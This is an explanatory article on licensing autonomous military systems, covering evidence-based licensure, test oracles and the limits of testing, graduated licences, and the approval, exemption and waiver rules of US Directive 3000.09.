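# Licensing Autonomous Military Systems: Dependability, Evidence and the Mission

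## What it means to license an autonomous military system

An autonomous military system is a machine or program that carries out a delegated task for an armed force without continuous human control. Some of these systems are weapons, but many others scout, carry supplies or sort sensor data. Commanders need some reason to expect that the systems they use will work in places where nobody has tried them. One idea is for an authority to license a system much as it licenses a driver, for named tasks under named conditions, once there is enough evidence that the system will do them dependably. Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) developed this idea in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the US Department of Defense.

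### What makes a system autonomous

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) adopts a definition of autonomy as a system's ability to achieve goals while operating independently of external control. The system must both direct itself towards the goal and keep going without outside help. The Department's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015‐2018* (2015), the report of a working group on the testing of autonomous systems, distinguishes autonomy from automation. It uses "automation" for systems that give predetermined responses in well-defined tasks, and "autonomy" for systems that can respond to situations nobody programmed or anticipated before deployment. By this definition, a thermostat is automatic, while a vehicle that computes a way round a fallen tree where its map shows open road is autonomous.

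Artificial intelligence is a common way to achieve autonomy, but the two are distinct. The Department of Defense notes in its guidebook that a vehicle without machine learning can qualify as autonomous, for instance if its navigation runs on complicated hand-written rules.

Autonomy also varies within one system, sometimes within one trip. Engineers speak of a human "in the loop" when a person must approve each recommendation, "on the loop" when a person watches and steps in if something goes wrong, and "out of the loop" when nobody supervises. Williams and Scharre, in *Autonomous Systems*, a NATO volume for defence policymakers, stress that autonomy is a capability of a system, and that the system operates within a framework of organisations, policies and human control. So it helps to ask which tasks people have handed over, and with what supervision, before asking whether the whole machine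 is "autonomous".

### Systems close to weapons

A weapon-adjacent system is an autonomous system that is not itself a weapon but whose output or behaviour affects the use of force or the success of a military mission. One example, from Tate and colleagues, is a drone that receives a point of interest and plans its own reconnaissance flight. High wind pushes the drone off its path and degrades its estimate of its speed, so it may hit trees, buildings or power lines. Faulty reconnaissance could do more harm than the loss of the aircraft. If the drone photographs the wrong ridge before a company crosses a valley, the company commander plans the crossing using false information.

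Software that proposes targets processes images or signals, marks some objects or people as likely targets and passes the list to an officer. It does not move or fire. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, mentions reports that Israel used AI for targeting in Gaza. A person may still approve every strike, but this is a limited safeguard. The Department of Defense gives the example of missile defence, where an incoming munition can leave the operator too little time to respond effectively, and where some operators blindly trust or distrust the system instead of using their own judgement. If an officer approves proposed targets under similar pressure, a software error can lead to a strike on the wrong people.

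An unarmed self-driving supply vehicle can also cause harm. It has to stay on the road, avoid pedestrians and potholes, monitor its own fuel and deliver its cargo. It may kill someone who had no part in the fighting if it fails to detect a pedestrian, or leave a gun battery without ammunition if it halts at every pothole. Yet US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in weapon systems*, does not apply to unarmed platforms or to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems.

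### Dependability

Dependability is the degree to which people can expect a system to behave as intended. Tate and colleagues use the word to cover safety, security, reliability and effectiveness. It makes sense to consider these together because a system can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a supply vehicle that never leaves the depot is safe but ineffective. Trust is different from dependability. The Department of Defense working group described trust as an attitude held by the people who deal with a system. Their perceptions and experience shape it, and it can be much higher or lower than the system merits.

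Predictive dependability is a narrower notion and a harder one to establish. It is the dependability that evidence gathered before deployment justifies expecting in missions the system has not yet carried out. All such evidence is about the past, and the same past event can support very different forecasts. Suppose a test vehicle hits a tree. Tate (2019), in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, lists what may lie behind it:

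- the sensors did not pick up the tree;
- the software did not classify it as a tree;
- the software had no information that trees are impassable;
- the planner computed a bad path;
- the planner accepted the collision in order to avoid a worse outcome.

If a vehicle hits a tree because of a sensor fault, the fault might recur mainly in fog or at dusk. If the planner steered into the tree to avoid a pedestrian and only dented the bumper, the planner may need no repair. Successes need explaining too, because a vehicle that missed the tree by luck gives testers little reason to trust it in the next wood.

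Gathering and judging this evidence is called test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Testers run the system and measure its behaviour, and evaluators judge what the measurements mean. Verification checks whether the system meets its specification. Validation checks whether it does what its users need under realistic conditions. A supply vehicle can pass verification and still fail validation if its specification was written for paved roads and the unit drives on forest tracks.

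### Certificate, licence, fielding, order

Several decisions must be made before a working prototype can be used on a mission, and people tend to confuse them in everyday speech. Certification is a formal finding that a system, or one claim about it, meets a stated standard. A safety board might certify that the reconnaissance drone detects buildings in flight. That finding doesn't by itself authorize anyone to test or field the drone, although regulations may require it first.

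A licence is an authority's permission for a system, or a team of people and machines, to carry out stated missions under stated conditions. The authority bases its decision on evidence, which may include several certificates. The drone, for example, might be licensed for reconnaissance in light wind over flat ground. The licensed conditions are the missions, environments and ways of operating for which the licence is valid.

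Approval to field is the decision to issue equipment to units. In US procurement, an official called the milestone decision authority decides whether safety, security, performance and risk are acceptable for the particular platform. Test results inform that decision, but the Department of Defense working group wrote that results from test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) do not by themselves mean that operational risk has been accepted, or that the system is certified or authorized to operate.

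The commander's order concerns one mission on one day. Suppose a brigade has received the drone, which is licensed for light wind, and tonight the wind is strong. An order to fly would breach the licence, even though the decision to field the drone was proper. On a calm night the licence would allow the flight, but the commander might still have good reasons not to fly.

### The parts of a licence

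Tate and colleagues use the comparison with a driver's licence to show how much of a licence consists of limits. A basic licence covers certain vehicles on public roads for certain purposes, but not buses, motorcycles or a commercial limousine service. A licence for a machine would need the same parts. The drone's column below is an illustration.

| Part of the licence | A driver | A reconnaissance drone |
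|---|---|---|
| Holder | A named person | The drone with a stated version of its software, or the drone together with a trained operator |
| Authority | The state's licensing office | A body with power to refuse, outside the development programme |
| Permitted tasks | Driving a car on public roads | Planning and flying a route to a point the operator names |
| Conditions | Glasses, if eyesight requires them | Daylight, light wind, flat ground |
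| Grounds for withdrawal | Dangerous driving, failing eyesight | Changed software, changed behaviour after learning, repeated departures from the expected standard |

The holder is the least obvious entry on the licence. For road vehicles, one authority approves the car and another tests the driver, and the two approvals are almost independent. Tate points out that for autonomous systems, a certifying authority might approve only certain combinations of people and machine, because only those combinations are dependable. A drone that is dependable with an experienced operator might then not be licensed to fly with a novice.

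The comparison is also useful for evidence, up to a point. A licensing office relies on the applicant's age, a completed driving course, a road test and any earlier record. Transport researchers Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle, who want self-driving cars to pass a licensing test, write in the University of Michigan's *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?* that most driving tests cover vision, knowledge of the rules, and the motor skills that driving requires. The result gives enough assurance for a license, though nobody takes it as proof beyond doubt.

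A road test can be short only because the examiner can assume so much about the applicant. Someone of sixteen or seventeen already knows that a ball rolling into the street may have a child behind it, and will probably pull over if something feels badly wrong. The examiner takes the applicant's age as evidence of this knowledge and judgment. A machine has no comparable upbringing, so an authority that copied the road test without requiring other evidence of them would license the machine on far too little. In the newest version of the licensing proposal, *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems*, Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026) suggest that familiar routines such as driving exams may build trust better than technical checklists do. They may well be right, but whether the trust would be deserved depends on what the exam tests.

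### Why nobody can test every situation

A licensing authority has to reason from partial evidence because testers cannot try the system in every situation it might meet. Certification of older equipment often assumed that a human operator would compensate when the machine met something its designers had not foreseen. An autonomous system has to manage without that help at least some of the time. The 2015 Department of Defense working group named four difficulties that prevent exhaustive testing.

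It called the problem of too many possible states "state-space explosion". The number of situations grows exponentially with the number of factors that matter. If only ten factors (light, rain, road surface, traffic and so on) describe the supply vehicle's surroundings, and each has ten settings, there are ten billion combinations. Testing one a minute would take about 19,000 years, and an eleventh factor would multiply that by ten. The Department of Defense puts the realistic number of combinations in the billions to trillions. These figures leave out time. What a system met an hour ago can affect what it does now, so testers would also need to cover sequences of situations. An engineer who tests a wing at a few loads can use a physical model to predict how it will behave at the loads between. A machine-learning component may have no such model, in which case good results at two test points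 guarantee little about the points between them.

Any list of test conditions goes out of date because environments are unpredictable. In one example from the Department of Defense, designers build a surveillance aircraft that navigates by GPS for use in a low-intensity conflict. The same surveillance is later needed in a war where GPS is unavailable. Even excellent original tests may have little bearing on the new mission. Opponents add to the difficulty by watching what a system does and changing their behaviour in response.

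Emergent behaviour is a pattern in a whole system that engineers could hardly predict from its parts. For example, twenty supply vehicles might each follow a sensible rule to take the fastest open road. If shelling closed the main route, all twenty would compute the same detour and block the same narrow bridge, though each would have passed its tests when tested alone. A second CNAS report (2025), published two months after *Safe and Effective*, treats such interactions between systems in a shared environment as a separate testing problem.

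The remaining difficulty is communication between people and machines. The Department of Defense describes a vehicle that drives itself on clear roads but pulls over when it detects a construction crew, signals a control room and waits for a remote operator to steer it through. Even if the driving software works well and the operator is competent, the handover can still go wrong if the signal comes late or the video does not show a worker directing traffic with a flag. Testing the handover therefore requires testing people as well, whose skill and attention vary.

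Tate and colleagues concede that none of the four problems is unique to autonomy, though autonomy and learning make them worse. Testing is still useful despite these problems, but somebody always has to argue that the results apply to the situations a mission will bring, and that argument can be good or bad.

### What exists today

No armed force appears to run a general licensing scheme of this kind, though partial equivalents exist. Tate observes that some US bodies for weapon and software safety already operate essentially as certifying bodies, but their work is poorly integrated with the rest of development and testing. The British Ministry of Defence's principal policy framework for the safe and responsible adoption of AI, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), is a directive and grants no licences.

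The closest match is "task-based certification", a method the Department of Defense recommends to its testers. Testers break a mission into tasks, build realistic scenarios for each and set measures such as accuracy, time and safety. They can then certify a system for limited operations with specific tasks, add more tasks as it matures, and withhold certification for any task where its trustworthiness remains unproven. This is close to a licence in substance, but it is only guidance, and the guidebook excludes decision aids that do not physically act, which include much of the software that proposes targets.

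## The proposal for licences based on evidence

Evidence-based licensure is a related idea that is older and more ambitious than task-based certification. Tate and colleagues set it out in detail in March 2016, in a study for the US Air Force Research Laboratory. They were most concerned about systems that learn, because such a system may later respond differently to an input it handled well in testing. Their paper is the founding text for the idea, but it is only a proposal and contains no trial on a real system.

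Tate and colleagues borrowed much of the scheme from software safety. Engineers used to vouch for critical software in aircraft and medical devices largely by showing that its makers had followed an approved process. As software grew more complicated, this looked inadequate, and safety specialists began to want an explicit argument, backed by evidence, that the product itself was safe. Engineers later extended the approach to security and reliability. In 2007 a committee of the US National Research Council recommended it for critical systems, and Tate and colleagues proposed using it for machines that make their own decisions.

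### Claim, evidence and argument

The scheme's basic unit is the dependability case, which consists of an explicit claim, evidence, and an argument that connects the two.

A claim specifies a behaviour and the conditions in which it must hold. "The drone will not crash into obstacles" is a high-level claim, and it depends on narrower ones, such as "the drone will detect man-made structures during flight". Computer scientists can break any such claim down into statements about what will never happen and what must eventually happen. For example, the drone must never hit a building and must eventually photograph the place the operator named.

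Some of the evidence comes from the development process, such as records of how engineers wrote and checked the software, or the developer's track record. The rest comes from the product, and includes test results, mathematical proofs about the software, earlier certificates for related claims, and the system's history of use in similar conditions. In a companion volume, also from March 2016, Tate and colleagues describe patterns in this record that should raise confidence more than passing a final exam. One is steady improvement over a long period. Another is a history of successful repairs. If engineers predict that a change will fix a fault, and it does so without causing new ones, they probably understand their system. Tate and colleagues give particular weight to good behaviour in circumstances nobody planned for, which they consider much stronger evidence than success in a rehearsed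 scenario.

These signs are sensible, but some are easy to misread. For example, a score may rise for two years on the same test range only because the developers have become familiar with that range.

Evidence needs an argument that connects it to the mission. As Tate (2019) wrote in *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?*, a conference briefing on test and evaluation, "A pile of evidence is not an argument." Suppose a drone has flown 500 times over open desert without a collision. Those flights support a claim about open desert. Applying them to a wooded valley requires an argument that the drone detects bare branches as well as it detects the few poles and sheds on the range, and the flights provide almost no information about branches.

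The authority then reviews all the cases and licenses the missions, environments and ways of operating for which the arguments hold. For an ordinary machine, the authority mainly needs assurance that the machine will carry out commands faithfully. An autonomous system also has to command itself by choosing a suitable action in time, often around people and other machines that react to what it does.

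### The answer key, the grader and the score

Nobody can collect evidence of good behaviour without first deciding what good behaviour is. For this purpose Tate and colleagues use a normative oracle. In software testing, an "oracle" is whatever testers use to tell a right result from a wrong one, and "normative" means that it sets a standard. It has three parts:

- **The answer key** is a specification of desirable and undesirable behaviour. For the drone, it might require a clearance of ten metres from every building.
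- **The grader** is a method of comparing what the system did with the answer key, such as a program that checks the recorded flight path against a surveyed map.
- **The score** expresses the result, either as pass or fail or as a degree, such as the number of metres by which the drone cut into its margin.

An oracle does not need to contain the best course of action, because testers can often score behaviour in hindsight. They can easily see that a vehicle stuck in a ditch has done badly, even when it is hard to choose a good path through the terrain. The grader can also be a person, and some standards will always rely on expert opinion.

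The companion volume distinguishes three levels of oracle. At the bottom are engineering checks, such as whether the voltage on a circuit stays within bounds. At the top are mission results, such as a safe landing. Testers already know how to handle both. The middle level covers questions such as whether a driverless car hesitates too long at a stop sign or makes too many left turns at busy times of day. No single sensor can answer these questions, and they do not follow directly from the mission. For the drone, one might be whether it habitually flies along ridgelines where an enemy can see it against the sky. Tate and colleagues expect middle-level oracles to be the hardest to write and the most useful for a licence.

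The proposed test framework has three elements. The first, the normative model, is the full set of oracles, written as software wherever possible. It describes good behaviour and does not simulate the drone or the terrain. The second, the embedded software testbed, runs the system's actual code in virtual or partly virtual surroundings, with simulated commanders and adversaries and, ideally, real people in some of those roles. The third is the physical system, which runs the same code in the real world.

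The normative model can stand in for parts that engineers have not yet built. They could test the drone's route planner before the obstacle detector exists by feeding the planner the detections that an ideal detector would produce. Testers can also judge the drone against the same model in the testbed and in the field. If the drone clears buildings by twelve metres in the testbed but by only four in the field, they know that the testbed leaves out something important, perhaps gusts between the buildings.

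### Why test the reasoning

When a vehicle hits a tree, the damage looks the same under any of the explanations listed earlier, from a sensor that failed to detect the tree to a deliberate choice of the lesser harm. Tate uses the example to argue that testers must measure a system's "thinking" as well as its performance. To find the cause, they would need the raw sensor data, the label the software gave the object, the map entry for whether a vehicle can drive through it, the path the planner computed, and the alternatives it rejected. Without those records, engineers might spend months retraining the software that recognises trees when the fault was in the map.

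The larger reason is that testers will try only a tiny fraction of the situations a system will meet, so they need a way to predict its behaviour in the others. Tate argues in the conference briefing that the reasons for a system's behaviour carry over to untested situations. If the system behaves well because it detects the right features and draws the right conclusions from them, it should also behave well where nobody has tested it.

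His briefing gives the example of PilotNet, a neural network from the chipmaker NVIDIA that steers a car. Researchers examined which parts of the camera image influenced the network and found that it all but ignored the road surface and responded to features that mark where the road ends. It also kept no internal map of the terrain. A car with this network might steer perfectly for thousands of miles on ordinary roads, and that record alone would not prompt a tester to try it on a snow-covered road or a desert track, where the edges are faint. A tester who knew how the network worked would want those trials before anyone licensed it for such places.

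The difficulty is finding out why a system acted as it did. Logging a path that a planner considered and rejected is fairly simple, but a neural network may not produce anything as easy to interpret. The Department of Defense now recommends "cognitive instrumentation", meaning tools built into a system to record its perception, reasoning and planning. But it acknowledges in its 2025 guidebook that resources for this are lacking and that the recordings may not make AI components understandable. The licensing scheme relies on evidence of a system's reasons to support conclusions beyond the tested cases, and nine years after the proposal this was still one of the least developed kinds of evidence.

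### How a licence grows

The reconnaissance drone shows how an authority could license a system in stages. Its developers find during testing that wind causes most of the trouble. Tate and colleagues suggest this sequence:

1. The authority first licenses the drone for self-directed reconnaissance in light wind over flat terrain.
2. It then licenses heavier wind over flat terrain, and light wind over terrain with obstacles, as two separate permissions.
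3. Only after further evidence does it license the drone for general operations, including heavy wind among obstacles.

Evidence that a drone is safe in each of two conditions separately is not evidence that it is safe when they occur together. Suppose that a drone strays one metre from its path in light wind and six metres in heavy wind, and that a route through a village leaves three metres of clearance. The drone would pass a test in heavy wind over open ground, where a six-metre error does no harm, and a test in the village in light wind, where it strays only one metre. It would still hit a house in the village in heavy wind. The licence has to state this limit explicitly, because a busy commander could easily assume that the two tests cover the combination.

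The same approach applies to the way people and machines share the work. An authority might license a drone under close human control before it licenses the drone to fly by itself. However, the companion volume suggests that licensing does not become steadily harder as autonomy increases. Pure remote control and pure autonomy both involve little exchange between operator and machine, while the arrangements in between require each to inform, correct and sometimes override the other. Partial autonomy may therefore need the most elaborate case, even though it sounds like the cautious choice.

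The companion volume uses graduated licences for teenage drivers as its model. Under the Maryland rules it cites, a new driver could not carry passengers under 18 from outside the immediate family for the first 151 days without a qualified supervisor. New drivers also could not drive alone between midnight and five in the morning, except for work, school and a few other purposes. An accident restarted the 18-month provisional period. The authorities developed such rules by observing a great many teenagers over a long time. A programme with forty drones has no such history, and successive software versions may differ from each other far more than teenage drivers do.

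A system with a narrow licence can still be worth fielding if the permitted missions are useful enough to the force. An aircraft intended for surveillance at any hour and in all weathers might enter service with a licence only for daytime flights in fair weather and low wind. Units would send back data from those flights, which the authority could use when considering a wider licence.

### From requirements to relicensing

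Most of this work has to begin long before anyone applies for a licence. The table lists the duties at each stage of a system's life.

| Stage | What people must do | Why it cannot wait |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | State wanted and forbidden behaviour, with assumptions about terrain, users and other forces, in terms that testers can score | Every oracle derives from the requirements |
| Architecture | Choose hardware and software structures that permit proof, testing and monitoring | A later change of structure can invalidate a proof |
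| Design | Build in ways to record and check the system's decisions, and weigh extra capability against the cost of testing it | Late additions can harm performance and make confidence harder to establish |
| Development | Certify claims one at a time, test modules alone and then together, and check the oracles and the testbed | Faults in the test equipment corrupt all later evidence |
| Fielding | License the missions and conditions in which confidence is highest, if they are useful enough | Experience in the field supplies evidence for a wider licence |
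| Use | Keep collecting data and compare decisions with the oracles | A growing mismatch can justify a recall |
| Relicensing | Repeat the dependability tests after upgrades or learning, then widen, narrow or adjust the licence | The old evidence describes a system that no longer exists |

The companion volume covers requirements in the most detail. It works through a self-driving lorry in six steps. The engineers specify what the whole lorry must do, how well, and in what conditions. They list the decisions this involves, such as when to move off from a stop sign, and then the kinds of change each decision must adapt to. Next they assign the decisions to components, choose a method of assurance for each component, and map how the components depend on one another.

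The step on adaptation matters most for military use. A damaged road sign is uncertain but does not react to the lorry. Other drivers react, though in fairly predictable ways. An opponent who studies the lorry and changes tactics could make a requirement that was right in spring wrong by autumn. Tate and colleagues accept that some requirements will expire, and describe writing these as one of the hardest parts of the process.

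Systems that learn are the hardest to relicense. They might be tested on a schedule, after a warning sign, or both. Oracles can check the learning process for such signs. The numerical weights in a learning algorithm should settle over time, so if they keep swinging back and forth, that counts against dependability even if every decision so far has been reasonable. An adversary might also teach the system bad habits by staging low-stakes encounters, then exploit the learned response when the stakes are high. If learning has narrowed the range in which the system is dependable, its owners may be able to reset it to the state in which they first fielded it.

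### Where the scheme is weak

Tate and colleagues concluded in 2016 that the available test and evaluation methods were not good enough to support fielding autonomous systems that learn. Several of the problems they identified also affect systems that do not learn.

**Vague requirements.** An oracle is only as good as the requirement behind it, and current practice seldom produces requirements complete and precise enough to score against. The Department of Defense gives the example of a robot arm that should avoid objects in its workspace while it picks up a tool. "The arm shall not contact objects" contradicts "the arm shall grasp the tool". A list of forbidden objects fixes the contradiction, but the list will omit something that later appears in the workspace. If the engineers delete the requirement as untestable, the testers have nothing to score against. The problem extends to policy.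 CNAS (2025) recommended that Responsible AI offices work with engineers on guidance that supports testable metrics, which suggests that such metrics are in short supply.

Tate and colleagues hoped that an authority could combine licences for components into a licence for the whole system without repeating long and expensive tests of it. The companion volume gives an example of compatible components, using invented figures for the lorry. One component detects stop signs with a probability above 99.999 per cent at 50 metres. The component that locates the sign needs detection of that quality at only 40 metres, so the first component meets its requirement.

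The same volume also shows how licensed components can fail in combination. A delivery drone has one component that works out its position and another that plans routes along major roads while avoiding trees and wires. Nobody tested either component against moving cars, so the drone may hit one even though both components work as licensed. In another example, the lorry's navigation software can handle rough ground but its drivetrain needs smooth tarmac, so the licence for the whole lorry must restrict it to smooth tarmac.

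An authority could start with only the conditions that all the component licences share. That would deal with the tarmac but not the cars, where the danger comes from a task that no component had. Tate and colleagues found little in the safety literature on how to compose module licences into system licences. Until there is a method, the authority will need substantial evidence about the assembled system, which removes much of the hoped-for saving.

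Suppose the oracle, the answer key used to judge the drone's test results, covers buildings and trees but omits power lines. The drone can then pass every test and still fly into a cable, and more testing with the same oracle will make people more confident without revealing the omission. Tate and colleagues recommend reusable oracles and testbeds, partly because checking them is laborious. Reuse would let many programmes share the work of checking, but it would also carry any undetected mistake into those programmes.

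A subtler error can arise when engineers move an oracle into the product, because the oracle then needs an outside check of its own. Tate and colleagues describe a fault in the Boeing 787's ADS-B equipment, which broadcasts the aircraft's position. Developers had a check for whether packets of transponder data were correctly aligned, and they built it into a routine that dealt with misaligned packets. But they set no standard for the routine and did not monitor it in testing, so they did not know how often packets were going out of alignment or how long the system took to recover.

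When a requirement changes during development, engineers must change the design and then have it relicensed. If the drone receives a heavier camera, it will handle differently in wind, and the case for flying in heavy wind no longer holds. The case for detecting buildings may survive, but only if someone recorded what it relied on. Explicit arguments therefore have an advantage over a general certificate of approval, because people can see which parts of the case a change affects. Frequent updates may cancel this advantage. The Department of Defense expects some systems to receive software updates weekly or even daily, and an authority that needs a month to re-examine each version would always be judging one that units had already replaced.

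A licence manages risk by limiting a system to the conditions in which it works. This requires that the failures cluster in conditions somebody can describe, as the drone's do in high wind. The companion volume briefly considers a system that fails 10 per cent of the time for no discernible reason, and suggests that people might consider it less dependable. No list of excluded conditions would remove these failures, so the authority could only accept the failure rate or refuse the licence. For software built on neural networks, this may be a more serious problem than any of the others, because it affects the basic idea of a conditional licence.

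### What came of the proposal

The Institute for Defense Analyses continued the work, although the word "licensure" became less prominent. In his October 2019 briefing, Tate described the task as building assurance cases, a common engineering term for structured arguments that a system is dependable enough to field in a given context. He complained that existing rules require separate cases for safety, cybersecurity and reliability, and asserted, expressly without proof, that a single case would be easier to make. His reason was that the same features of autonomy threaten all three qualities. *T&E of Cognitive EW* (Tate, 2020) then applied this approach to electronic warfare systems with AI capabilities.

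The work also reached the people who test military equipment. The institute identified ten recurring difficulties in testing autonomy, including recording machine reasoning, emergent behaviour and changes after fielding. Its analysis became the basis of an online course that the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the Pentagon's procurement staff, opened in September 2019. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook takes several of its definitions from that course. It also recommends assurance cases, continuous testing and certification task by task, so a large part of the 2016 scheme now appears in official guidance in some form. The guidebook provides for withholding certification, but it leaves organisational roles and responsibilities out of its scope, so it does not specify which authority should have the power to refuse. It also lists the calculation of overall confidence from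 the evidence among the unsolved difficulties of assurance cases. Tate and colleagues had hoped for a degree of confidence, preferably expressed as a number.

A more recent proposal starts from a different place. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, criticise the technology readiness levels that the US military uses to judge new equipment. This scale runs from 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, where the system has proved itself in operation. An AI component can reach level 7, a prototype demonstrated in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. Browne, an Air Force test pilot, and Bailey, of the National Intelligence University, would add five criteria that a system must satisfy before full deployment:

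- **Alignment:** the system pursues the commander's goals within legal and ethical limits.
- **Justified confidence:** test results give good grounds to trust it, including under stress.
- **Governance:** named people oversee it, track its versions and monitor it in service.
- **Data readiness:** the training and test data suit the intended mission.
- **Human readiness:** operators and commanders know how to use it and where it fails.

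Browne and Bailey cite none of the institute's papers, yet they propose several of the same measures. They want independent assessors, reassessment when a new kind of failure appears in the field, and caveats such as "do not use in X condition", which work as licensed conditions. They also add a useful criterion for data. If developers trained a drone's vision software only on summer images, its rating for winter operations would be low even before it had flown in snow. Tate and colleagues could count the same fact as evidence from the development process, but their scheme does not require anyone to look for it.

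Their framework gives reviewers much less help with the judgement itself. It has no counterpart to the normative oracle and no method for linking a piece of evidence to a particular claim. A system is ready when it scores "satisfactorily" on all five criteria, but the reviewers must decide what "satisfactorily" means. Browne and Bailey acknowledge that alignment is partly a normative judgement and that assessments of human readiness can be subjective.

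The two proposals also differ on what to do when evidence is missing. Browne and Bailey would sometimes let a force deploy a system that only partly meets a criterion, if the need is urgent and leaders know about the shortfall and take steps to reduce the risk. Under evidence-based licensure, the authority would limit the licence to the uses that the evidence supports. If only half the operators had finished their training, for example, it could license only those operators to use the drone. Browne and Bailey's approach is more realistic about wartime, when commanders will sometimes use whatever they have. But a narrower licence is more useful to the officer who must decide whether to launch, because the officer can check the wind and the operator's training record against it. A report that the drone was "partially ready" in governance would be little help.

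## What military rules already require before deployment

Officials already apply rules to autonomous systems before units receive them, and some of these rules include much of what a licence would. The fullest set for weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, first issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. We can compare such rules with a licence by asking who decides, what evidence they use, which conditions the decision covers, and what review follows.

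### Directive 3000.09

The directive calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets that an operator has selected. A missile fired at a ship that a sailor selected is semi-autonomous, even if it steers itself for the last few miles.

Testers must examine both kinds. Their tests, together with training and doctrine, must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts, and that it will finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that can't stay within those limits must stop or ask the operator for more input. Scharre (2023), who led the drafting of the 2012 version, notes in *NOTEWORTHY* that it said "ensure" and calls the new wording softer. The new wording is also more realistic,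 since no test programme can ensure behaviour across billions of combinations of conditions.

The directive gives no figure for "sufficient". The standard rises with the harm an unintended engagement could do, and an under secretary must oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The glossary defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting mission objectives, so never firing is not enough for a weapon to pass.

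Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon also needs the approval of three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
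| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force | Demonstrations have shown that the system, its training and its doctrine allow this |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions | Tests have assessed the system under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Tests have shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour |
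| Later changes | No separate check | A monitoring regime can detect changes in environment, data inputs and use |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

Like a licence, these approvals have a limited scope. A modified version that differs substantially from the approved one in its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures may fall outside the approval and need both reviews again. For example, if officials approved a weapon for finding radar trucks in open desert and engineers then adapted it to find the same trucks in towns, the new version would probably need their approval too. Scharre considers this requirement for modified versions one of the most consequential additions of 2023. Commanders in the field must also use a weapon in ways consistent with its testing, its certification and the training of its operators.

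The rule is weaker when conditions change around an unmodified weapon. If the enemy starts using better decoys, the service that owns the weapon must notice and may have to run more tests, but the text doesn't clearly require the three officials to review the weapon again. Their approval also has no expiry date. They must verify that tests took place under realistic conditions, but nobody has to write down the argument that connects those tests to the missions the weapon will fly. Tate and colleagues would make that argument the main part of the application.

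### Exemptions, waivers and an unknown record

Four groups of weapons skip the senior review, though not the testing:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, if they target objects and not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by targeting objects;
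- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as some jammers do.

The third exemption is the loosest. Scharre points out that it lacks the condition about sudden or massed attacks. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told the trade publication Breaking Defense that in enemy territory almost any weapon could count as "defending" the vehicle that carries it. A robot dog carrying supplies could be fitted with an autonomous cannon and could fight any enemy tanks it came near, without any senior official having approved the design. The tanks would count as objects, although they usually have people inside.

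The directive also does not cover the science and technology phase, when engineers build early prototypes and run field experiments, according to Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the policy in 2023. But it does apply once the military uses a prototype in operations, because it counts any operational use as fielding, even if the programme still calls the weapon a prototype.

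The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", a term the directive does not define. Human Rights Watch (2023) counts this waiver among the directive's significant loopholes. The separate duty to test still applies, but senior officials no longer check whether the tests were good enough, at a time when pressure to accept poor tests is likely to be strongest.

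Congress has responded by requiring reports. Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* requires the secretary of defense to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, with the reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists two earlier laws. One requires notice within 30 days of any change to the directive, and the other requires an annual report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These laws let Congress question a decision after officials have made it, but they don't give Congress or anyone else the power to block it.

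It is unclear how often officials have used the senior review, the most licence-like procedure in US military policy, and they may have used it very little. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed it. Breaking Defense offered two possible explanations: either no programme had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality, or officials had granted waivers. At a symposium in 2022, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*, Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had triggered the complete process. By October 2023 the department would not say whether any system had gone through it, as Vincent (2023) reported. The public has no example of an approval or a refusal from which to judge how the reviewers weigh evidence.

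### What falls outside the directive

The directive covers only weapon systems, so it does not apply to the reconnaissance drone or the self-driving supply vehicle. It would apply to the drone if a unit mounted a weapon on it, but until then no under secretary has to check whether the drone photographs the right ridge.

It is less clear whether the directive covers software that proposes targets. The directive uses the department's dictionary definition of "weapon system", which includes the weapon and its related equipment. The directive also lists finding possible targets, showing them to an operator and ranking them among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon. An image classifier inside a missile launcher therefore has to meet the testing requirements. The same classifier on an intelligence officer's laptop, sending a list to whichever unit has a gun in range, may not count as part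 of any weapon system, although its mistakes would be just as deadly. Battle-management software raises the same problem. The directive excludes cyber capabilities, and Horowitz told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already govern them.

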